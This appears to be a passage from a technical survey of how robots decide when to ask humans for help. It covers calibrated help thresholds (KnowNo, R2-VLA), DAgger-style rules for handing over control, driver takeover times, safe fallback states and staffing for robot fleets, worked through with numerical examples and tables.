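Here F is the number of failures observed, and B is the number that would occur if each run failed independently with probability ε. Suppose the limit is 10% and a candidate completes 50 runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 10%, the probability of seeing no failures would be 0.9^50, or about 0.0052. This is slightly above the cut-off of 0.005, so the candidate does not pass. One more successful run would lower the probability to about 0.0046, and the candidate would pass.

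The cut-off is so strict because there are ten candidates. If each unsafe candidate had a 5% chance of passing, and all ten were unsafe and independent, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. Dividing 5% by ten, called a Bonferroni correction, keeps the probability that any unsafe candidate passes below 5%. With a single candidate, 29 runs without a failure would have been enough.

The count of failures includes dropped objects, misread scenes and bad advice from the helper, which KnowNo's guarantee does not cover. If the helper is often wrong, fewer candidates will pass, and possibly none. If none pass, the engineer has to accept a higher limit or find a better helper, but knows this before anyone relies on the robot.

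Testing ten candidates with 200 runs each takes 2,000 runs, which is manageable in simulation. On a real arm, at two minutes per run, this would take 67 hours, and a person would have to be available to help throughout. Using fewer runs makes it harder for a candidate to pass, so the robot asks more often. R2-VLA asked at 55% of decision points with 50 calibration runs per candidate and at 46% with 400, while the success rate hardly changed.

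Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is the sum of the expert's failure rate, the estimated gaps at every decision point where the robot acts by itself, and a term for errors in those estimates. It shows why an accurate signal matters, but it is hard to use for setting a threshold because it includes a factor for how strongly small differences in movement affect what happens next. This factor may be very large when a gripper either catches the handle of a mug or just misses it.

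### Results with R2-VLA

Liu and colleagues tested R2-VLA with three policies on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table gives averages over four sets of tasks. In the random-asking control, the robot asked at the same share of decision points as R2-VLA.

| Policy | Success without help | Success with random asking | Success with R2-VLA | Decision points with a request |
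|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 54.9% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 60.3% | 68.6% | 33.3% |

With π0-FAST, asking at random moments raised the success rate by 2.7 percentage points, and using the learned signal to choose the moments raised it by another 6.5. For all three policies, more than two thirds of the improvement came from the timing of the requests. This is stronger evidence for a signal than KnowNo's trials provide. Liu and colleagues also used the same procedure to set thresholds for two other signals. With π0-FAST, both led to a lower success rate than the learned signal and more requests for help. The entropy of the policy's actions led to 70.2% success with requests at 59% of decision points, and the visual distance between the current scene and the retrieved examples led to 68.1% with requests at 60%.

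With π0-FAST, the expert still supplied the actions at almost half of all decision points, and more than a quarter of tasks failed anyway. The expert was a separately trained policy, not a person. It answered immediately, took control without any delay, and had training data that included the demonstrations set aside for evaluation. A person who had to take over an arm this often might do considerably worse.

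R2-VLA reached its target in 11 of 12 combinations of policy and task set. The exception was π0-FAST on a set that tests handling different objects, where 78.9% of runs succeeded against a target of 80%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the limited number of evaluation runs may explain the difference, which is plausible for a gap of about one percentage point.

The thresholds chosen for π0-FAST succeeded less often in evaluation than in calibration on all four sets. Three of the sets had a failure limit of 20%, so a threshold passed the binomial test only if at most 25 of its 200 calibration runs failed, a success rate of at least 87.5%. In evaluation, the success rates on these sets were 83%, 79% and 83%. On the fourth set, the test required about 50%, and the result was 43%. Some decline is normal, because a threshold is more likely to pass when its calibration runs happen to go well. But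 a decline on all four sets suggests that the calibration runs may have been easier than the evaluation runs, which used different recorded demonstrations. If so, a shift of several percentage points occurred within a single simulator, where conditions are far easier to control than in a home.

### What an average can hide

Both methods limit the average failure rate over all cases. Suppose a kitchen robot has a limit of 15%, and 1% of the requests it receives could start a fire. If it fails on 10% of the ordinary requests and on every dangerous one, its overall failure rate is 10.9%, which is within the limit.

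Failures can concentrate in one kind of case, as a harmless example from KnowNo shows. A person told the kitchen robot to put "the soda" in "the drawer" when there were two sodas on the counter and two drawers below it. Only one of the four possible meanings passed the cut-off, so the robot put the Coke in the top drawer without asking, which happened to be right. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice of drawer to the language model's bias towards top drawers over middle ones. People who wanted the middle drawer would therefore repeatedly get the wrong result, even while the average success rate stayed on target.

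The guarantees also count every failure equally, whether the robot drops a cup or starts a fire. KnowNo and R2-VLA only record whether the task succeeded. Risk control in general allows any loss between 0 and 1, so an engineer could count a fire as 1 and a dropped cup as 0.01. This would require a different test, since the binomial test only works for losses of 0 or 1.

Another remedy is to calibrate separately on dangerous cases, but these are hard to collect. To be 95% sure that a single threshold fails in at most 1% of them, an engineer needs at least 299 dangerous cases in a row without a failure. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, the robot would have to handle about 30,000 requests to encounter 299. Engineers would have to stage most of them, and the staged cases might differ from real ones in ways that matter. For rare and severe dangers, a fixed rule is probably a better safeguard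 than a statistical threshold. For example, a rule could forbid the robot from ever putting metal in the microwave, or require it to always ask first.

The targets are also modest. On LIBERO's longest tasks, R2-VLA's target was 35% or 40% success, depending on the policy, so a robot could meet it and still fail most of the time.

### When conditions change

The most demanding condition is that later cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of clear requests and 50% of ambiguous ones. If 20% of the calibration cases are ambiguous, the average failure rate is 14%, within a limit of 15%. In a household where 60% of requests are ambiguous, the same robot with the same threshold fails 32% of the time. Ren and colleagues drew their calibration and test cases from the same lists of objects and instructions, so their results don't show what happens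 when the distribution changes. They suggest that a robot could collect calibration cases at home from its future user, who would state what each request meant. At 400 cases per home, this would be a lot of work for the user.

Another objection, raised by Karli and colleagues' work on INSIGHT, is that a fixed threshold treats each step separately and ignores how the signal has developed. KnowNo's calibration on whole tasks partly answers this, because its guarantee covers the complete sequence, but the robot still compares one score at a time with the threshold. Another reason the fixed threshold did badly in Karli and colleagues' tests is that entropy was a weak signal. Engineers could instead use risk control to set a threshold for the output of INSIGHT's network. If a signal barely distinguishes good steps from bad ones, a threshold can compensate only by making the robot ask more often.

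A robot that learns from its helpers can itself change the conditions under which its threshold was calibrated. When the expert corrects R2-VLA, the software adds the correction to the stored examples. The policy's weights stay the same, but it may now receive different examples in the same situation, which can change both its actions and its uncertainty estimates. Liu and colleagues therefore collect corrections for a fixed period, update the examples and then repeat the calibration with new starting positions. To keep the overall chance of an unsafe threshold below 5%, they divide that 5% among the rounds. With five rounds and ten candidate thresholds, each test has a cut-off of 0.001. If the limit on the failure rate is 10%, a candidate would then need 66 runs without a failure, compared with 51 for a single round.

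Over these rounds, the π0-FAST policy succeeded more often and asked for less help, and after the first update it met its targets on all four task sets. The best threshold changed differently across the sets, so an engineer couldn't have guessed the right adjustment. Recalibration matters for safety as well as efficiency. For example, Yuan and colleagues' robot took more failed actions after learning from corrections.

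Fresh calibration can't respond to changes between rounds. Zhao's *Towards Proactive Robot Learners that Ask for Help* describes methods that adjust continuously using people's feedback. The software draws an interval around the robot's predicted action, and the interval is wide when the prediction is unreliable. Whenever a person shows the robot what to do, the software widens the interval if the person's action falls outside it and narrows the interval if the action falls inside.

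A simple rule of this kind widens the interval by 0.85 units after each miss and narrows it by 0.15 units after each hit. These adjustments cancel out when 15% of the person's actions fall outside the interval, so the rule steers towards that rate even if the person's habits or the surroundings change. It doesn't need a calibration set that represents future conditions. But it only guarantees the long-run share of misses, so the robot can still make many mistakes just after a change. An action inside the interval also doesn't always complete the task.

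Zhao's first method, ACQR, needs feedback at every step, which few people would be willing to give. A later method, IQT, works with occasional feedback. ConformalDAgger uses IQT's intervals to decide when a robot should ask for a demonstration. Zhao reports that the intervals widened when the expert began doing the task differently, and that the robot asked for more help than it did with EnsembleDAgger and quickly learned the new way.

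If a robot gets feedback only when it asks, nobody corrects it when it is confidently wrong, because it doesn't ask, and the interval stays narrow. ConformalDAgger addresses this by also letting people step in whenever they like, but this works only if somebody is watching.

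## Handing over control while the robot is moving

Asking for help lowers the error rate only if the handover itself does little harm. A kitchen robot that asks before it touches either bowl has almost no risk of this. The risk grows when the robot or its surroundings are moving, because the person needs time to take over and may want the robot to do something quite different from what it is already doing.

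### Who decides when to switch

The best argument for a human-gated arrangement, in which a watching person decides when to step in, is that people notice errors the robot's software misses. *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm pushing a plug into a socket. The plug can look fully inserted in a fixed camera's image when it isn't, while a person nearby can see the gap. An uncertainty signal computed from that image might stay low, in which case the robot would not ask for help. A person who has been watching also already knows the situation and can take over when ready.

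A robot-gated arrangement, in which the robot decides when to switch control, lets the person do other work or look after several robots. Watching the robot is also hard because, as Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *LazyDAgger*, a person who decides when to hand control back has to guess what the robot will do next.

### Early switching rules

Most switching rules come from the DAgger family of training methods, but a fully trained robot can also use them to decide when to ask for help.

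In the original DAgger, a weighted coin toss at every step determines whether the robot carries out the teacher's action or its own. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, began their test of DAgger with an 85% chance of using the teacher's action. If the tosses are independent, control would then change hands at about a quarter of all steps (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). A driver in this position finds that the car responds to the wheel only some of the time. Kelly and colleagues explain that people experience this as a delay in the controls and may overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when they set an aircraft oscillating. Software that switches between two controllers can also make the system unstable, even when each controller is stable on its own.

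SafeDAgger replaced the coin toss with a prediction. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to judge from the camera image whether the car's action would be too far from the expert's. The expert takes over if the network predicts that

(car's action − expert's action)² > τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. The expert doesn't have to do anything until then. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed fewer actions from the expert than DAgger, and the trained car drove more laps without crashing. But the "expert" was a program with full information about the simulated track, so the test says nothing about how quickly a person could take over. Zhang and Cho also compared only steering angles, so a car that steered correctly but failed to brake would have counted as safe.

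A fixed limit on the difference between two actions is too loose next to a wall and too strict in open space. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore added a second condition. The robot keeps control only if its action is close to the expert's and several copies of its policy also agree with each other:

difference from the expert ≤ τ and variance among the copies ≤ χ

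Menda and colleagues reason that experts usually stay away from danger, so a state that is unfamiliar to the robot is more likely to be dangerous. This reasoning fails for jobs in which experts routinely work close to danger, such as surgery near an artery. The first condition also requires the expert to supply an action whenever the copies agree. This is no burden in simulation, the only setting in which the method was tested, but a person would have to keep steering even while the robot was carrying out its own actions instead of theirs.

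HG-DAgger, published a few months later, let the person decide when to take control and when to return it. In a test car, the driver took control by turning the steering wheel and returned it by pressing a button. The obstacles were simulated, and a separate safety driver monitored the real vehicle. In simulation, cars trained with HG-DAgger improved faster and more steadily than cars trained with DAgger, as measured by collisions and road departures per metre. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method doesn't suit settings where a person can't quickly recognise danger and react to it.

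HG-DAgger also records how much the copies of the policy disagree each time the driver steps in, and sets a threshold by averaging the last quarter of these values. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a finished car could switch to a more cautious controller when disagreement exceeds this threshold. The threshold would depend on when drivers chose to step in during training, but nobody would need to take over on the road.

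### LazyDAgger's two thresholds

With a single threshold, control can switch back and forth rapidly. Suppose the difference between the robot's action and the person's is 0.9, 1.1, 0.95, 1.05, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 at seven successive steps. With a threshold of 1, the person takes over at the second step, the robot at the third, the person at the fourth and the robot at the fifth. If the robot instead gives up control when the difference rises above 1 and takes it back only when the difference falls below 0.4, the person takes over at the second step and keeps control until the seventh.

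LazyDAgger uses two thresholds in this way. Before a handover, the software has to estimate the difference by predicting what the person would do, as in SafeDAgger. Once the person is in control, it can measure the difference by comparing their actual movements with the ones the robot would have made.

Hoque and colleagues measure the person's burden in units of the time one action takes:

burden = L × number of switches + number of actions by the person

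where L is the time needed for one switch in either direction. A person who takes over ten times for two actions each has a burden of 20L + 20. If they take over twice for ten actions each, it is only 4L + 20. When a switch takes as long as five actions, these come to 120 and 40, although the person performs 20 actions either way.

In the main experiment, a real robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. Over ten trials with each method, it succeeded twice with SafeDAgger's rule and eight times with LazyDAgger's. It never succeeded without help. SafeDAgger's rule led to 53 switches and 34 actions by the person, compared with 21 switches and 43 actions for LazyDAgger's. If L is 5, the burden on the person is 299 with SafeDAgger's rule and 148, about half as much, with LazyDAgger's.

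SafeDAgger tended to take control back before the person had got the cloth through the difficult part. Five of its eight failures were trials that reached the 15-action limit. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot didn't ask for help when it should have, which is a fault in the signal for requesting help rather than in the handover.

However, handing over control was easy in this task because the cloth lay still while the person clicked on an image to choose where to grip it and where to pull it. Hoque and colleagues state that their method assumes the task can pause during a handover.

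### ThriftyDAgger's budget for requests

A robot can be in a familiar state and still be about to fail. For example, a ring may be wedged against the side of the peg it is supposed to slide over. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, call such places bottlenecks and combine two signals to detect trouble. Novelty is the variance among several copies of the policy. Risk comes from a network that estimates the chance of reaching the goal from the present state, with later success counting for less:

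risk = 1 − estimated chance of success

The robot asks for help if either signal exceeds its threshold. It regains control when its planned action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median risk of the states it has visited.

Engineers choose a budget for requests, such as 1% of steps, and the software sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 1% of past states exceed each one. Because either signal can trigger a request, the total can be nearly twice the budget. In the main simulation, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The budget limits how often the robot asks, but not how long each intervention lasts.

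In that simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. The team trained the robot with each method and then tested it both alone and with help.

| Method | Who decides to switch | Success alone | Success with help | Interventions per successful trial | Person's actions per successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 4.0 | 19.5 |
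| LazyDAgger | Robot | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 1.7 | 12.6 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.2 | 17.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.4 | 21.3 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials when it could ask a person for help, and the person performed about a fifth of the actions. When a person instead watched a less capable robot and decided when to step in, that robot also succeeded every time, with slightly less work for the person. ThriftyDAgger seems to need both novelty and risk as signals for requesting help, because the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with novelty alone and 12 of 20 with risk alone. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

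LazyDAgger's result is harder to explain. Help made little difference to its success rate, and SafeDAgger outperformed it, reversing their ranking in the cloth experiment. Long interventions help little if the robot doesn't ask for them at the right moments, so neither rule is a safe default for a new task.

The strongest evidence for robot-gated control comes from the team's study with several robots. Ten people each supervised three simulated arms doing the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game between requests for help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three arms and had no game to play. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 each with LazyDAgger and HG-DAgger, and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger, 21 with LazyDAgger, and 18 with SafeDAgger.

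People who only watched therefore got less done than people who played a game and responded to well-timed requests. This is consistent with the earlier result, in which one person watched one robot. Together, the results suggest that having a person watch is an excellent safeguard when there is only one robot, but works poorly with three.

A late response also did little harm in this study. An arm that had asked for help stood idle until its turn came, for an average of 26 time steps with ThriftyDAgger, and the ring didn't fall and nothing drove into the arm while it waited.

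### Handing control back

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) is designed as much for ending an intervention as for starting one. It stores camera images and actions from successful runs. Five times a second, it finds the stored moments that look most like the present one, up to 16 of them, and selects the three whose actions are closest to what the robot plans to do. It then computes how well the images match and how far apart the actions are. If either score is outside its limit for two checks in a row, a person takes over.

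While the person is in control, the policy keeps making plans but doesn't carry them out. The robot regains control when both scores pass two checks in a row, under stricter limits than those for losing control. Tang and Zhi set the limits using successful demonstrations kept out of training. Each limit for losing control would reject about 5% of the moments in those demonstrations, and each limit for regaining it about 30%.

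While the robot works alone, the software compares the scene only with the moments in its memory that should come next, so a robot that keeps repeating a failed grasp eventually runs out of matches. After a person has intervened, the software searches its whole memory, because the person may have completed part of the task.

The person controls the robot by moving a pair of "leader" arms, which the robot's arms copy. While the robot works alone, the leader arms follow the same commands as the robot's arms. This makes the switch smoother because the leader arms are already in the right position when the person takes hold of them.

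Tang and Zhi tested the system on seven tasks with a real two-armed robot. They trained an initial policy on 30 demonstrations per task, then collected corrections and retrained it twice. They compared this with letting a person decide both switches and with training a policy on ten additional full demonstrations. The table shows success rates over 25 runs per task.

| Task | Initial policy | More full demonstrations | Person decides switches | AutoIntervene |
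|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking apart a pegged object | 16% | 60% | 56% | 72% |
| Passing a wooden potato between hands | 44% | 64% | 80% | 76% |
| Folding a towel | 56% | 68% | 100% | 96% |
| Packing a towel into a bag | 24% | 40% | 36% | 60% |
| Packing a box with a lid | 8% | 60% | 92% | 100% |
| Sorting wooden plants | 24% | 32% | 56% | 72% |
| Packing a towel into a box | 44% | 68% | 60% | 84% |
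| Average | 30.9% | 56.0% | 68.6% | 80.0% |

AutoIntervene used an average of 123 seconds of human control per task, compared with 180 seconds when a person decided when to switch control and about 466 seconds for the additional demonstrations. The runs in the table show that AutoIntervene collects useful corrections in little time, but they don't test whether its handovers keep a task in progress from failing, because the robot worked without help in all of them.

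A smaller test examined the handovers. As the robot was about to open a box, the researchers moved the box by 5 cm so that the grasp would fail. AutoIntervene requested help in all ten of these runs, returned control correctly each time, and interrupted none of the ten normal runs. An adapted version of LazyDAgger requested help in four of the ten disturbed runs and interrupted eight of the ten normal ones. It also never returned control to the robot, because the robot's planned movements continued to differ from the person's. A method that used the same novelty threshold for switching to the person and back to the robot often returned control to the person immediately after the robot had regained it.

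These results strongly favour separate rules for the two switches, but they cover only one movement in one task. Ten normal runs without an interruption are also compatible with a true interruption rate of up to about 26%. A request counted as correct if it came within three seconds after the failed grasp, which is soon enough when the gripper has missed a lid but too late when it has dropped a glass.

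### When the switch causes a collision

A sudden change of control is more dangerous if the robot can't hold still. Kobayashi (2025), in *CubeDAgger*, tested this with a four-legged robot that had to scoop up three balls with a net attached to its body. Under EnsembleDAgger, the robot's policy soon took control and made mistakes. The person could regain control only if their command differed enough from the robot's, so they deliberately exaggerated their movements. When control switched back, the robot suddenly carried out the exaggerated command and hit the walls before the person could correct it.

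Suppose the policy is moving the robot's body left at 0.2 metres per second while the person uses the control to command 0.5 metres per second to the right. When control switches to the person, the commanded velocity changes by 0.7 metres per second within one control step, which lasts a thirtieth of a second on this robot. A robot arm that stops before the switch avoids such a jump.

Kobayashi's method, CubeDAgger, combines the person's command with those of ten copies of the policy at every step, instead of switching control between the person and the robot. The person's command counts for more when the copies' commands are uncertain or far from it, so control can shift gradually. The robot completed all its training runs safely, and a person could train it in 30 minutes. HiL-ResRL blends more simply, by scaling down the person's correction and adding it to the robot's own movement.

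There is little evidence for blending because Kobayashi found the EnsembleDAgger test too tiring for the person and stopped it after one trial. Blending also has a serious drawback for a robot that asks for help. CubeDAgger makes shared control safer, but it needs a command from the person at every step, so the person can't do other work. Blending can also be wrong when two good actions lead in opposite directions. If the robot steers left around a post and the person steers right, averaging their commands sends the robot into the post.

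### How long drivers take to respond

Drivers of partly automated cars are a well-studied example of people taking over a moving machine. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) found that drivers took longer to take over, on average, if they were holding a device or doing something else that required looking away from the road. They also took longer if the situation was less urgent, if they hadn't already experienced a takeover in the experiment, or if the car gave no request or only a visual one, without sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect.

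If a reliable car asks for help only once a year, its driver gets almost no practice and may respond slowly. Drivers' other activities are just as much of a problem, because much of the appeal of a car that asks for help is being able to look away from the road.

The analysis covered 129 studies. Their results vary widely, as Zhang and colleagues note, so no single delay fits every situation. The table below shows how far a car travels at constant speed during four assumed delays.

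| Delay | 30 km/h | 50 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8 m | 14 m | 28 m |
| 3 seconds | 25 m | 42 m | 83 m |
| 5 seconds | 42 m | 69 m | 139 m |
| 10 seconds | 83 m | 139 m | 278 m |

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h detects an obstacle 150 metres ahead and asks its driver to take over. If the driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 55 metres to stop, so the driver has about 3.4 seconds to start braking. The car stops in time if the driver takes three seconds, but hits the obstacle at about 54 km/h if the driver takes four. If the car immediately brakes by itself at the same rate, it stops 95 metres before the obstacle.

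A handover should allow for drivers who are much slower than average. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. If the standard deviation were half the average, a driver two standard deviations slower than average would take six seconds when the average is three, and twelve when it is six. Two of the researchers caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) that individuals can take much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions are outliers among takeover times. They add that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well they then drove.

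A request to take over works much better if the car can make it early. If a map shows roadworks two kilometres ahead, a car travelling at 100 km/h will take 72 seconds to reach them. Even a driver who is reading has time to put the book away, look at the road and take the wheel. If the driver doesn't respond, the car still has time to slow down or pull off the road.

### Where a machine can wait

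A safe stop is a state in which a robot can wait without adding danger. It is useful only if the robot can reach it without help and if the state remains safe for as long as a person might take to answer. A robot often doesn't need to stand still to wait safely, and standing still is often not enough to make waiting safe.

A car that stops in the middle of a junction blocks other traffic, perhaps including an ambulance, and another driver may not see it in time. Some driverless taxis have stalled in this way. The safe place to stop is before the junction, so the car should check whether it is likely to need help before entering. If it has already entered, clearing the junction slowly and pulling over is usually safer than stopping to wait for advice. The car therefore needs a simple way to do this even when its main planning software has failed.

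A robot arm holding a hot pan can stay still as long as its motors have power and its grip holds, which may be enough for a short question. Holding the pan for ten minutes is riskier, because the grip may slip or someone may walk into the pan. Cutting the power could be worse if the arm sags or the gripper opens. It is safer to put the pan down on a heatproof surface, but the robot has to check that one is free before it lifts the pan. Whenever it can, the robot should put the pan down before a person takes over, because even a small jump in the command during the handover could spill the contents.

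A drone can hover while it waits for a person to answer, but hovering uses up its battery, so an engineer can treat hovering as a safe stop only if it has a time limit. Suppose the drone has six minutes of flight left, needs four to return and must keep one in reserve. It can wait one minute for an answer and must then fly home, even if no one has responded. If it had asked with 15 minutes left, it could have waited ten. Once it no longer has enough power to return, it has to land nearby, and the best landing place depends on whether there are people, roads or water below.

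In each case, the machine has to start its fallback while there is still time to complete it. The threshold for asking therefore depends on both the chance of an error and how the machine's options will narrow if it waits. A drone with a 5% chance of needing help should ask earlier than a robot at a kitchen counter with the same chance, because the drone will have fewer options later.

| Situation | Can the machine wait? | When to ask | If nobody answers |
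|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a bowl on a counter | Yes | Before touching either bowl | Leave both bowls where they are |
| Folding a cloth | Yes, between movements | Before the next pull | Leave the cloth on the table |
| Moving a hot pan | Only briefly | Before lifting it | Put it down in a place checked beforehand |
| Crossing a junction | Yes, before the line | Before entering | Stay behind the line or take another route |
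| Approaching an obstacle at speed | No | While already braking | Stop without help |
| Flying a drone | Until it must turn back | With time to spare | Fly home or land |
| Moving a legged robot near a wall | Only if it can stand stably | Before a difficult movement | Slow down and stand still |

The experiments with cloth, rings and boxes support handing over control in the first two situations, where a robot loses little by pausing and the main difficulty is choosing the right moment. They provide little support for it in the others, where the robot needs a fallback that works without a person, and a request for help can only improve on that fallback. Engineers can test the fallback by running the robot with a helper who never responds. If the robot then hits the obstacle or runs out of battery in the air, the design depends on someone answering in time, and a faster helper would only make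 accidents less frequent.

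## How much help a robot needs, and what it costs

A well-timed request for help does no good if nobody is free to answer it. In the example of 1,000 decisions, the error rate rises from 3.4% to 6.7% if half of the requests get no answer and the robot carries on by itself. Anyone who runs a group of robots therefore has to estimate how much help the robots will need. Published figures are hard to use for this because researchers count help in different ways.

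### Measuring help

Suppose a warehouse robot packs 200 boxes in an eight-hour shift and makes 20 decisions per box. It asks for help 24 times, on 16 of the boxes. Twenty of these requests are questions that take a person 15 seconds each, and four are takeovers that last five minutes each.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per step | 24 of 4,000 decisions | 0.6% |
| Trials with at least one request | 16 of 200 boxes | 8% |
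| Requests per hour | 24 in 8 hours | 3 |
| Share of time under human control | 20 of 480 minutes | 4.2% |
| Share of the shift a person spends helping | 25 of 480 minutes | 5.2% |

If the software decides twice as often, requests per step fall to 0.3%, but nobody's work changes. If engineers replace each takeover with ten 15-second questions, requests rise from 3 to 7.5 per hour, but the person's work falls from 25 minutes to 15. The most useful figures for planning staffing are requests per hour and the average length of each request, because multiplying them gives the amount of work. None of the five measures includes the time a robot spends waiting or a person spends watching.

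Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, propose a single measure for a whole fleet, which they call return on human effort:

return = (helpers / robots) × total reward / (1 + total time spent helping)

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps. Suppose a fleet of 100 robots with 10 helpers earns a reward of 1 for every finished task. If it finishes 5,000 tasks with 2,000 time steps of help, its return is 0.25. If it finishes only 100 tasks but gets no help, its return is 10. The measure is therefore misleading unless the fleets being compared finish similar amounts of work.

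### Choosing a point on the curve

Changing the threshold for asking produces a curve of task success against help rate. The curve runs from the robot's success rate when it never asks to the person's success rate when they make every decision. A fair comparison of two methods holds either the help rate or the success rate fixed. Sometimes one method has both a higher success rate and a lower help rate, as R2-VLA's learned signal did compared with entropy.

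If one method succeeds more often than another but also asks for help more often, it can help to consider mixing a method's thresholds for asking. Suppose method A succeeds in 80% of trials at a threshold that leads to one request per trial, and in 92% at a threshold that leads to three. Tossing a coin before each trial to choose between the thresholds gives 86% success with two requests on average. A method B that reaches 84% with two requests is therefore worse than A, although neither of A's thresholds alone gives both more successes and fewer requests than B.

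To pick a point on the curve, an operator needs to know how much a failure, a request, and a delay each cost. Suppose each request takes $1 of a person's time and leaves the robot idle for four minutes, at 10 cents a minute. A request then costs $1.40 in total. The table shows the average cost per trial at four settings.

| Requests per trial | Failure rate | Cost if a failure costs $2 | Cost if it costs $10 | Cost if it costs $100 |
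|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $0.40 | $2.00 | $20.00 |
| 0.1 | 12% | $0.38 | $1.34 | $12.14 |
| 0.3 | 6% | $0.54 | $1.02 | $6.42 |
| 0.8 | 3% | $1.18 | $1.42 | $4.12 |

Under Chow's rule, with costs in dollars, the best setting is 0.1 requests per trial for the cheapest failures, 0.3 for the middle ones and 0.8 for the most expensive. Going from 0.1 to 0.3 prevents 0.3 failures per extra request, which pays off if a failure costs more than about $4.70. Going from 0.3 to 0.8 prevents only 0.06 failures per extra request, so a failure has to cost more than about $23 for the increase to pay off.

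The cost of a delay depends on how busy the helpers are. If robots stand idle for 30 minutes per request instead of four, each request costs $4. If each failure costs $10, making 0.1 requests per trial then becomes cheaper than making 0.3 ($1.60 per trial instead of $1.80). An operator therefore can't choose a threshold without knowing how long the robots will wait, which itself depends partly on the threshold.

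### Staffing a hundred robots

Suppose 100 robots each ask for help twice an hour, and each request takes three minutes. That makes 600 minutes of help per hour, enough to keep ten people fully busy. Ten people could keep up only if the requests were evenly spaced. Real requests come irregularly, so some helpers are idle at times. They can't make up that lost time when requests pick up again, so a backlog builds.

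The standard formula for this situation is

average wait = chance of having to wait × length of help / (people on duty − average number busy)

It assumes that requests arrive independently and that the length of help varies randomly around its average.

| People on duty | Share of time they are busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 91% | 68% | 2 minutes |
| 12 | 83% | 45% | 40 seconds |
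| 13 | 77% | 29% | 17 seconds |
| 15 | 67% | 10% | 4 seconds |

Waits grow steeply near full load because the last term in the formula, the spare capacity, approaches zero. With 11 people, only one is free on average. If the robots ask 5% more often, that spare capacity halves and the average wait rises from two minutes to five. A small change in the robots' surroundings, such as a new type of packaging, could easily cause that many extra requests.

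The formula also assumes that requests keep coming at 200 per hour, no matter how many robots are waiting. In reality, a waiting robot sends no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but only because fewer robots are working.

An operator can shorten waits without hiring anyone by having helpers share the fleet. Suppose 12 people each look after their own eight robots, and each robot asks for help twice per hour of work. The average wait is about 3.3 minutes. If the same 12 people share all 96 robots, the average wait falls to about eight seconds, because nobody sits idle while another person's robots wait. However, a helper may need longer to understand what an unfamiliar robot is doing.

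### Requests that arrive together

These calculations don't hold when many robots need help for the same reason. Suppose the lights fail in the warehouse and all 100 robots ask at once. With 12 people and three minutes per request, the last robots wait 24 minutes and the average wait is 11 minutes. Reaching every robot within three minutes would take 50 people, about 40 of whom would have nothing to do in an ordinary minute. A power cut in San Francisco caused this problem for driverless taxis when it prompted many of them to ask for help at once.

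Some forms of help create such surges by design. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies how to staff a remote centre that gives driverless vehicles "look-ahead assistance". A vehicle that expects trouble sends its current state to the centre, where software simulates several ways the situation could develop. People at the centre each choose or draw a path for one of these futures, so the vehicle already has an answer when the situation arises. Simulating more futures prepares the vehicle better, and giving the same future to several people makes the answers more accurate, but each request then occupies a group of people at once.

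When requests arrive in groups, a site needs many more staff, even if the total amount of work stays the same. In the warehouse example, an average of ten people are helping at any moment. If requests arrive one at a time and no robot has to wait, that number has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so 16 people allow a margin of two standard deviations. If the same requests arrive in groups of ten, the standard deviation is about 7.4 and the same margin requires 25 people.

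Daw and colleagues warn that bell-curve estimates like this one can be inaccurate for rare peaks, which matter most here. They instead calculate the chance of exceeding the centre's capacity by modelling the workload as a level that jumps when a batch arrives and then gradually falls. They conclude that remote centres already needed far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. This is plausible, since a safety driver is occupied even when the car needs no help. But a remote centre can run out of available people, which can't happen when every car has its own driver.

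### Which robot to help first

When several robots are waiting for help, someone or something has to decide which to help first. Before 2022, researchers had mostly studied this problem for robots with fixed policies. One approach prioritized mobile robots by estimating how soon each would stop. With Fleet-DAgger, Hoque and colleagues extended the problem to fleets that learn from the help they receive.

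In Fleet-DAgger, software gives every robot a priority score at each time step. A free helper goes to the robot with the highest score, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if people are idle. Each takeover lasts a minimum time so that helpers don't keep switching between robots. The team's preferred ranking puts stuck robots first, such as those that have fallen over, because they do no work until someone resets them. Robots with an uncertain policy come next, followed by those that are likely to get stuck soon.

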